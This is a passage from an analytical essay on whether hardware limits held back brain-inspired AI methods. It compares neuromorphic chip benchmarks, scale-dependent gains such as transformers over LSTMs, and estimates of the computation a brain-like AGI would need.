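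Since 2025, several groups have compared neuromorphic chips with ordinary ones on small tasks. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (Meszaros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) tested the recognition of spoken keywords. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) tested a network that keeps learning from a few examples of each class, and *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) used the chip to steer a robot. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compared chips on sparse coding, which describes an image with as few features as possible. In *All On-Board* (2026), the chip learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard toy problem. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 simulated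 a network that generates paths.

| Task | Chip | Accuracy | Energy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | Loihi 2 | Almost the same as on a GPU | Up to 250 times less than a small GPU | Up to 18 times faster |
| Continual learning | Loihi 2 | 6.2 points below the most accurate method | 403 times less than that method on a small GPU | 6.5 times faster |
| Robot control | Loihi 2 | Less precise than on a GPU | About 8 times less than a GPU | Over twice as many decisions per second |
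| Sparse coding of images | Loihi 2 | Not the point of the test | Much less than a GPU | Slower, often by a wide margin |
| Balancing a pole | Loihi 2 | Equal success | Over 1,000 times less than an ordinary processor | 2.8 times faster per update |
| Generating paths | SpiNNaker2 | Not the point of the test | Orders of magnitude less than a GPU | 200 to 480 times faster per step |

The energy savings are large, but the comparisons make the special chips' advantage look bigger than it is. A GPU spends most of its time waiting when it runs a tiny network one step at a time. In the path experiment, the GPU took 2.4 milliseconds per step and an ordinary processor took between 1.1 and 2.4, so the GPU's parallel hardware gave no speed advantage. SpiNNaker2's advantage also shrank once the experimenters counted the time and energy of communicating with the chip. The 20-fold efficiency gain reported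 for the robot experiment is for energy multiplied by delay, while the network's own energy use was about eight times lower.

The continual-learning experiment gives the best evidence on the memory limit because the same algorithm ran on Loihi 2, a GPU and an ordinary processor. Loihi 2 used 183 times less energy than the GPU and 70 times less than the ordinary processor, although it did more operations. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* attributes the saving mainly to doing each operation next to the memory that holds the connection strength it uses.

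None of these results shows a spiking network that is more capable than an ordinary one. On five sensing tasks, including spoken keywords and muscle signals, *EdgeSpike* averaged 91.4% accuracy, against 92.6% for a compact convolutional network. The gap was between 1.1 and 1.4 points on every task. That loss would often be acceptable in a battery-powered sensor, but these results give a laboratory trying to build the most capable model no reason to switch.

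Spiking networks also still depend on GPUs, which suit them badly. Meszaros and colleagues trained their keyword network on GPUs and then moved it to Loihi 2. Moving a network this way reduces its accuracy, because chips like Loihi 2 store numbers with fewer digits. *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition* (2025) addresses this problem for a gesture recogniser. The recogniser used 0.765 millijoules for each millisecond of input, or about three-quarters of a watt, which is low but far from the brain's efficiency.

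### Can the lottery excuse any failed idea?

Critics can fairly object that people can excuse any failed idea by saying it lost the hardware lottery. Someone promoting a bad idea can always say that the right machine doesn't exist yet, and no experiment on existing machines can prove them wrong.

The claim that an idea lost because hardware didn't suit it can be tested by counting operations instead of hours on problems small enough for any machine. Convolutional networks would have passed this test in 1990, since they recognized digits well on a workstation that didn't suit them. Capsule networks mostly fail it because they did badly on CIFAR-10. Spiking networks do well on energy use but fall slightly short on accuracy. A method that outperforms others only at a large scale would fail the test unfairly, so failure is evidence against an idea but not proof.

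A second objection is that brain-inspired chips have existed since at least 2012, and no leading general-purpose AI model runs on them. If the brain's way of computing had large advantages for AI, somebody should have found them by now. But the early chips had a different purpose. *Constructive community race* (2025) explains that SpiNNaker's designers wanted to simulate spiking networks at the speed of real brains. Its processors had no hardware for decimal arithmetic, which training by backpropagation normally needs. So the fact that nobody trained a leading model on SpiNNaker is almost no evidence about how useful spiking networks are for AI.

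Defenders of brain-inspired chips also say that the ideas can't be fairly tested on chips that lack software and large budgets. Earlier unconventional machines give this argument some support. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes dataflow computers, which start each operation as soon as its inputs arrive, much as a spiking chip does. Researchers built working versions, but they never sold widely, perhaps because the software was complex, existing programs expected conventional computers, and ordinary chips kept improving. Anton, a machine for molecular simulation, ran about 500 times faster than the commodity hardware of 2008. An unusual machine can succeed when a sponsor wants one particular calculation enough to pay for everything the machine needs.

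Nobody has run a serious full-size trial of a large spiking model. Storing the 70 billion connection strengths of Meta's Llama 2 language model, at one byte each, would take about 550 Loihi 2 chips. The full SpiNNaker2 machine, with a planned 70,000 chips, could hold them several times over in its on-chip memory alone. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) cites research that tried language modelling on one of these chips. A full-size trial looks physically possible, but it would need software that doesn't exist and a training method that works at that scale.

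The lack of software is only a partial defence of spiking networks. Graphics cards had no software for neural networks in 2005 either, but a few researchers used them anyway because even a clumsy program sped up work they already wanted to do. Spiking chips offer much larger savings in energy, but on small tasks where few people spend much on energy. If someone showed that a spiking network could match an ordinary language model of modest size at a tenth of the energy, funding would probably follow quickly. The lack of such a demonstration is moderate evidence against spiking networks, and stronger evidence than their absence from leading models.

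Zador, Fellous and colleagues blame access as well. They write that academic groups can't get the memory connections and manufacturing needed to test their chips at a realistic size, and they want a successor to MOSIS, an American programme that made chip-making affordable for universities from the 1980s. They also suggest using the neural processors already in smartphones. This would repeat the history of graphics cards, which researchers used after consumers had paid for them.

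### Chips designed around successful models

Researchers ran neural networks on hardware made for games, and engineers now design chips for these networks. According to the Hot Chips slides, machine-learning researchers helped design Google's board by specifying what the most advanced models needed. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, says an earlier Google chip did 30 to 80 times more operations per watt on neural networks than the alternatives. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip pays off only if people use it for the same purpose for more than three years. Development takes another two or three years, so a company that starts on a chip today has to guess what people will run five or six years from now, and it is safest to guess that they will run what already works.

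Yazdanbakhsh worries that chips designed for the Transformer could push other designs aside, though he adds that the hardware lottery also speeds up progress on ideas that fit. Saphra and colleagues are more optimistic. They advise researchers to write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Sparse networks are a partial example. By 2020 manufacturers had begun to sell chips that handle some kinds of sparsity, but only after engineers agreed that sparsity would make existing models cheaper.

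If a special chip is 30 to 80 times more efficient than the hardware an idea can run on, the idea starts five or six doublings behind. That equals 7 to 13 years of hardware progress at a doubling time of 18 months to two years. An idea with a real advantage smaller than 30-fold would look worse than the method it should replace.

But even ideas that fit the hardware badly are easier to try now, because researchers have far more compute than anyone had in 1990. The A100, a GPU from 2020, has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. Even if a badly fitting idea ran at only 1% of that speed, the chip could do as much arithmetic as AlexNet's whole training run in under two days. A student can therefore test a new idea from the brain on photographs at a scale that would have needed one of the world's fastest computers in 1997.

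Hardware becomes an obstacle later, when an idea has to compete with the best models. Meta used about 1.72 million hours of A100 time to train the largest Llama 2. A design that needed the same arithmetic but ran ten times less efficiently would take about 17 million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the bill would rise from about $3.4 million to $34 million, and a sponsor would have to pay it before knowing whether the design was any better. Programmers can avoid most of this extra cost when they can rewrite an idea from the brain as large matrix multiplications, as Chellapilla's group did with convolution. The cost remains for ideas that depend on sparse activity, precise timing or connections that change while the network runs, which are among the features of the brain that current AI systems use least.

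## Do new methods still need scale to show their value?

Some designs suit the hardware perfectly but look unremarkable in small experiments, because their advantage grows with the amount of computation. Even when such an idea is complete and correct, its inventor may have to wait for bigger computers to show its value.

The 44-fold gain since AlexNet was measured at one fixed level of accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues treat compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). If an old method reaches a certain performance with C FLOP, the new method reaches it with C ÷ f(C). A scale-independent method has the same f at every size, so if it halves the compute needed in a student's experiment, it also halves it in the largest training run. For a scale-dependent method, f rises with C and can start below 1, in which case the new method does worse than the old one in small experiments.

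### Transformers against LSTMs

The LSTM, published in 1997, reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million connection strengths and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They scored each network by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. Since text is never fully predictable, they assumed that no network can get below a loss of 1.9, and they fitted a curve to the rest:

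loss − 1.9 = a × C⁻ᵏ

For the transformer, a is 86.2 and k is 0.093. For the LSTM, a is 39.7 and k is 0.067. Ten times more computation therefore removes 19% of the avoidable loss of a transformer but only 14% of an LSTM's. Setting the two curves equal gives

f(C) ≈ C^0.28 ÷ 4,200

so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the loss falls. To reach a loss of 5.3, where a network typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 200, the transformer needs 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. At a loss of 4.4, or about 1 in 80, the factor is 29. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 77 for the computing budgets of 2017. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers saved a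 factor of 352 in computation.

They found one other change that depends on scale, in how developers divide computation between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into the network. Two years later, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that network and text should grow about equally. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 23 word pieces per connection strength, close to Chinchilla's 20, and the two rules perform equally well. At 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives only about one. By 2023 the better division was worth a 3.7-fold gain. Later researchers found that Kaplan's group, which had set out to measure the effect of scale, reached the wrong conclusion partly because its networks were small.

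The other advances added little. Four updates to the transformer since 2017 together gave a 1.33-fold gain and barely changed the slope of the curve. Gundlach and colleagues credit another twofold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few of their many specialist sub-networks for each word. All the gains together come to about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare each gain's share on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

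Small networks benefited far less from the same ideas. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of better hardware.

They also found that the gains overlap. Multiplying the separately measured gains of all the changes suggests the modern transformer should beat the LSTM 21.7-fold at the easier target, but the measured figure is 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. An old idea could likewise perform worse when tested inside a design built around other ideas.

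### A transformer on 1990s machines

The fitted curves give a rough idea of what someone would have seen if they had thought of the transformer in the 1990s and compared it with an LSTM.

| Machine and running time | Computation in FLOP | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation of 1989, one month | 2 × 10¹² | 0.6 |
| Sun workstation of 1989, six months | 10¹³ | 1 |
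| Cray Y-MP at a tenth of its peak, one month | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 |
| ASCI Red at a tenth of full speed, one week | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 12 |

On the Sun, the transformer would have looked worse than the LSTM after a month and no better after six months. A workstation 30 times faster would have shown a gain of about 1.7 in a month. Gundlach and colleagues measured similar gains from ordinary choices, such as 1.67 from a better rule for updating the connections, so a careful experimenter could easily have attributed the difference to tuning. Only someone with a supercomputer would have seen a clear win.

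The first three rows are extrapolations, because they lie below 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the fits begin. The Sun's figures are particularly doubtful. A run of 10¹³ FLOP is enough to train a network of about 200,000 connection strengths, and with the experiment's vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, that leaves only four numbers to represent each piece. The predicted loss of about 7.2 is probably close to what a program could get by learning only how common each word is. A researcher of the time would have used a smaller vocabulary, perhaps single letters, and the comparison might have come out differently.

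Two other results support the general pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the transformer's gain at the easier target was 5.9, close to the fitted 7.9. An earlier study of speech also found that LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes.

The table counts operations but doesn't measure speed. A transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to go through them in order. Modern GPUs can use this parallelism, but a workstation with one processor could not, so the 1990s researcher would have missed that advantage too.

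### Methods that help at every size

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large sizes. They tested several on small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million connection strengths, training each network for 50,000 steps. They then divided the number of steps the unmodified network needed to reach a certain loss by the number the modified network needed.

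| Method | What it does | Gain, 50 million strengths | Gain, 110 million strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Rescales the activity inside each layer | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the position of each word | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares some calculations to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

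In the smaller network, sparse attention doubled the compute needed to reach the same loss, so a group that could train only that network would have dropped the method. In the larger network, sparse attention needed almost no extra compute.

In the larger network, sparse attention reached a published loss of 3.418, against 3.542 for the unmodified network, which suggests that the method had started to help. Sanderson and colleagues define their score so that a method that gets below the unmodified network's final loss should score at least 1, so the 0.96 is probably a mistake. Their evidence is also thin because they tested only two sizes and stopped training at about a twelfth of the steps the larger network needs to finish learning. The methods they class as independent of scale also lost part of their advantage in the larger network.

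Researchers still disagree about which methods depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with computation. The basic idea dates from 1991, but developers of large language models adopted it only in the past decade, so it may have had to wait for scale. By contrast, Forethought describes research in which filtering the training text helped small models but became useless or harmful with enough computation.

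### How much computation did the inventors need?

A method that only helps at a large scale might still be discoverable at a small one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the computation behind 36 methods used in two open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer ran on a single machine with eight GPUs and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as training AlexNet 80 times. The supercomputer ASCI Red, at a tenth of its full speed, would have needed nearly 13 years to run them.

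About half of the 36 methods would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more computation than GPT-2's training run used, or more hardware than eight of Nvidia's recent H100 GPUs. That is very little equipment for a large AI company, but eight H100s do about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about 8,000 times as many as the supercomputer ASCI Red did in 1997.

Among methods that needed a substantial amount of computation, the total also rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose only 1.3-fold. Researchers were therefore spending more on each method, but Barnett's figures don't show whether they had to. A group with less hardware might have reached the same conclusion with smaller experiments. His totals also leave out failed experiments and, in most cases, the later work that confirmed a method at full size.

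Barnett concludes that limits on computing power would probably not slow the invention of new methods much, while Gundlach and colleagues think they might. They disagree partly because Barnett gives each of the 36 methods equal weight, while most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct comes from the transformer alone. Its inventors used modest equipment, and most of its value appeared later, when others trained much larger models.

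More computation also makes a good method easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of somebody who discovers the transformer only in 2026 and implements it badly. The result might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the advantage would still be obvious. The same researcher at a 1990s workstation would have needed excellent tuning to see any advantage. If this is right, an idea that depends on scale is likely to be found, or found again, soon after computers become fast enough. That could help explain why several forgotten ideas returned within a few years of one another around 2012.

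### How far to trust the large figures

The largest networks in the LSTM comparison took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The 352-fold figure therefore depends on extending the curves to about 100,000 times more compute than the data cover. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain by 2023 changes if the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with 3,360-fold originally. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular multiple.

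The comparison may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling up LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Other estimates roughly support the figure for 2017. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the results in the original transformer paper, and another group estimates 60-fold. No comparable check exists for 2023 budgets, because nobody has trained an LSTM of that size.

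The methods themselves are a biased sample. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss the problem in an appendix. The usual model is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training computation. They contrast it with an extreme alternative,

capability = min(A, T) × T

in which methods help only up to the level that the computation can support. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, and capability stays at 100. If T is 1,000, the same improvement in A raises capability from 10,000 to a million.

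Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress so far has favoured large scale, but suggest this may be because developers were scaling. A company that expects to train a model ten times larger next year looks for methods that will work at that size. Someone with little computing power has no reason to look for such methods and couldn't confirm that they work. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might find methods that make much better use of small training runs. So the findings of Gundlach and colleagues may reflect what well-funded laboratories chose to look for, and undiscovered methods could be quite different.

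The same reasoning applies to the 1990s, when small machines and small image collections favoured methods such as the support vector machine.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claims that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He says most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case the best way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the general methods overtake the specialised ones. Nielsen, in notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the main methods that keep succeeding.

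For much of the period, researchers' assumption that their computing power would stay constant matched their experience. If Moravec was right about the plateau, someone planning a project in 1985 had seen little change in 25 years. Sutton's advice became much easier to follow once computing budgets began to rise.

The convolutional network fits Sutton's bitter lesson only in part. It learns its features, as Sutton would expect, but its built-in assumption that a useful feature can appear anywhere in an image is specialised knowledge, and that assumption stayed in use as much more computation became available. *A Better Lesson*, a reply that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published within about a week, describes the preference for massive computation over specialised structure as common among newer entrants to AI, but the convolutional network used both.

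We also can't use Sutton's distinction to predict which of two general methods will work better. The LSTM and the transformer both learn from examples, without built-in rules of grammar. The transformer overtook the LSTM because its loss falls faster as computation grows, which researchers had to learn by measurement.

### What this means for the older cases

None of these methods came from neuroscience, and all the experiments used language, so the experiments can show only that a correct idea could have failed a fair test for lack of scale. That is a plausible explanation of what happened to layered networks in general in the 1990s and early 2000s. It is less convincing for convolutional networks, because their early success with digits showed that they had an advantage at small sizes too.

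Not every idea that fails in a small experiment would do better at scale. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested behaved much the same at every size, and a small experiment is enough to judge a method of that kind fairly.

Researchers can at least test whether an idea needs scale. An idea that only needs more computation should gain on its rivals as the networks grow, even while it still performs worse. The case for capsule networks would be stronger if their gap to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 shrank steadily over several sizes. The same applies to the small loss of accuracy in spiking networks. Such a test takes far less computation than a full-size trial. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. The result would still be provisional because, as Kaplan's mistake showed, trends measured on small networks can change at larger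 sizes.

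## Would a neuroscience discovery now bring AGI closer?

If hardware caused the past delays and is still the input in short supply, it seems a discovery about the brain would change the date of AGI only if suitable machines already existed. A discovery made this year might then wait decades, as the neocognitron did.

### The latest date decides

AlexNet could not come before the last of its indispensable inputs, and the same holds for AGI. We can group the inputs into ideas, computation and data, and add the time people need to notice an idea, believe it and build on it:

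arrival = max(ideas, computation, data) + uptake

Each name in the brackets stands for the date when that input is ready. "Ideas" covers both findings about the brain and the engineering methods that make them work. The table shows what happens if the ideas come 15 years earlier and everything else stays the same.

| Case | Ideas ready | Computation ready | Data ready | Uptake | Arrival | Arrival with ideas 15 years earlier |
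|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs | 1989 | 2009 | 2009 | 3 years | 2012 | 2012 |
| AGI, if today's computers are large enough | 2045 | 2021 | 2020 | 3 years | 2048 | 2033 |
| AGI, if it needs much larger computers | 2045 | 2035 | 2020 | 3 years | 2048 | 2038 |

The dates for photographs are roughly real and treat LeCun's digit network as the idea. Having that idea earlier would not have brought success with photographs any sooner, because affordable computation and ImageNet came twenty years after it. The 2045 date for AGI is invented for illustration. If today's computers are large enough, having the missing idea earlier would bring AGI the full 15 years sooner. If AGI needs computers that nobody will have until 2035, it would bring AGI only ten years sooner.

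The readiness explanation can therefore imply that computation limited progress in 1980 but that ideas may limit it now. This follows if computation was the last input to arrive before AlexNet, because computers have improved enormously since then. This leaves out how the inputs depend on one another, but it reduces the question to how much computation a brain-like AGI would need. Brain-like here means built on the main learning algorithms of the human brain, whether copied or reinvented.

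### What a lifetime of learning would cost

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which compares four ways of estimating the brain's computation. He gave most weight to counting the signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range probably also covers the changes that happen during learning, though he is less sure of that.

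Another method estimates the whole brain's compute by scaling up from the retina, because programs can partly imitate what the retina does. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling up from newer neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Nobody knows how much of the detail in these networks matters.

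Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. In 2020, ten graphics cards costing about $10,000 each could together reach a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

That is the cost of running a brain. To estimate the cost of training one, we can multiply by the roughly 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, that a person takes to grow up and learn a profession:

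10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime estimate. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times that estimate. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Where developers published too little, Epoch estimated the computation from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small compared with a factor of 500. Grok 4 already topped the list in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invited forecasts on whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027. Developers often keep their figures secret, so the true maximum may be higher by now.

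Epoch also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. We can use that rate to estimate when the largest training runs matched the computation in a human lifetime of learning.

| Assumed speed of the brain, FLOP per second | Lifetime total, FLOP | Grok 4 compared with it | When the largest runs reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times larger | Before 2020 |
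| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times larger | About the end of 2021 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times larger | About 2024 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times smaller | About 2030, if growth continues |

Enough computation already exists for the whole of Carlsmith's main range. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips five weeks at a third of their peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $1.7 million, half the estimated cost of the largest Llama 2.

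Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making AI models run efficiently, is much more pessimistic. According to *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, he estimated that the brain's algorithms need 10²¹ FLOP per second and considered this out of reach for the rest of the century. The growth of data centres has made that prediction hard to defend. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated the number of runs possible each month. Twenty a month is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Epoch expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. By Dettmers's estimate, that single site could run the brain's algorithms in real time, but simulating thirty years of learning would still take about 17 years.

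### What could use up the margin

Several things could use up the factor of 500. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, made the same multiplication in a 2020 draft forecast of AI timelines, then raised the total about a thousandfold, partly because human designs tend to be much less efficient than biological ones. That gives 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's total. She gave this approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because it implied that AGI would take so little computation that somebody should have been able to build it already.

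Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, has answered both points. He thinks the thousandfold allowance counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into arithmetic for chips. He adds that the absence of an AGI that runs on little compute proves little, since nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has found. The second reply works only if the missing algorithm is hard to find, so only someone who already accepts that the brain's method is very different from today's can take it as support for the claim that ideas are now the constraint.

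A brain-like method might also run poorly on today's chips because the brain's signals are highly sparse, as a reader noted in a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. If 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses each second and a program has to fetch a one-byte strength for each, it must move 10¹⁴ bytes per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, moves about 10¹² bytes per second. The program would need about a hundred cards to move the data, although one or two could do the arithmetic.

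If a poor fit with existing hardware made an idea a hundred times less efficient to run, a lifetime of learning would take the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary work, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The hardware lottery would make the idea expensive to try, perhaps too expensive for universities, but a large company could pay for it today.

A more serious threat to the margin is that a new method might learn less efficiently than a person. Training a human engineer for 20 years takes 20 times the computation the brain does in one year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, suggested a ratio of several hundred million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a year of work is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a ratio of 300 million implies some 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times Grok 4's total. The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore applies only to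 a method that shares the brain's ability to learn from little experience. If a discovery explained, say, one part of the visual system but not this ability, training would still take far more computation.

Gaining experience could take time too. If a learner had to spend thirty years handling objects with a robot's hands, faster chips would not shorten that time. Byrnes expects videos, books and simulated worlds to supply most of the experience a learner needs, and computers can replay those quickly. He does not know to what extent copies of a learner could study different things at once and then pool what they had learned, as today's neural networks do. Some learning has to happen in order, since nobody can follow advanced mathematics before learning arithmetic.

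### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes thinks the margin is far larger than 500. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes that the method has been widely known for three years, giving programmers time to make it efficient.

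The card's peak speed is 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals in the brain, favours a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second, and allows one FLOP for each signal. He then argues that programmers who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to imitate its neurons. His analogy is the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that copied the console's behaviour almost perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but less faithful programs played the same games on the 25-megahertz computers of the 1990s. By analogy, he would cut the estimate for the brain by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number.

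For comparison, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over 10⁹ seconds, that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just below Grok 4's total. Computation is therefore roughly sufficient now even by this estimate, which Byrnes considers too high by a factor of over 3,000.

Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 100 terabytes, or more than 4,000 cards with 24 gigabytes each. Byrnes argued that those synapses store only about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books, he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, which no longer fits on a single card. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the computing needs of brain-like AI, thinks that training would take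 about a thousand cards because of its memory needs rather than its arithmetic.

Whether an AGI needs one chip or a thousand matters greatly for who could build it and whether governments could stop them. It matters much less for timing, since many companies own far more than a thousand.

Byrnes has also claimed that a single card could train an AGI from scratch, as well as run one. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning takes 10²³ FLOP, or about 38 years on an RTX 4090 at peak speed. The further hundredfold cut reduces this to about five months, so his claim about training depends heavily on that cut, which he doesn't justify.

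He also sees no need for chips that imitate neurons. The brain runs on about 20 watts. A computer 10,000 times less efficient would draw 200 kilowatts, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $20 an hour, about as much as a modestly paid worker. Spiking chips could become attractive later, for robots or for cheaper operation, but by this argument AGI could be built without them. Zador, Fellous and colleagues, by contrast, want new chips as well as new neuroscience.

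### Would a new method start small or large?

Some researchers who replied to Byrnes accept that a better method may exist but expect it to need heavy computation at first, because the earliest version of any technology is usually crude. If the first brain-like learner were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, it would need about 10²⁷ FLOP, and a company with a huge data centre would have it long before anyone could run it on a gaming computer. Developers would also probably combine it with language models, so progress would come in steps.

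Byrnes expects a much more sudden change. He thinks that once a brain-like method does anything language models can't, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will turn it into a system that outperforms people in nearly every field. He reasons that any obstacle serious enough to keep the method from becoming superhuman would have kept it from doing anything impressive.

The convolutional network is a counterexample to the general form of this argument. It read postal digits well in 1989, but obstacles that hardly affected digits kept it from leading on photographs for 23 years. Byrnes could fairly answer that the network lacked the necessary hardware and data, which now exist. But he would then be conceding that an impressive first result does not show that the rest will come quickly.

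Other critics say that graphics chips lack the brain's connectivity. Neurons reach distant parts of the brain in a few steps, while messages travel far more slowly between chips than within one. Byrnes calculated that if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most connections would be short enough to stay inside one chip. The long-range connections would still cross between chips, and no one can determine how much that would slow the algorithm because it hasn't been written.

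### How soon would companies use it?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even people who think language models will never become AGI should not expect a long wait for it. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer was published, and he says most of that time went on scaling up. Now that the data centres exist, any leading company willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

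He also estimates when the next method might appear, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will typically last about a more. In mathematical form,

chance of waiting longer than t years = a / (a + t)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so by this calculation there would be a 50% chance that an equally important advance comes within nine years, and a 25% chance (1 − 9/12) that one comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there would be a 25% chance within about five years.

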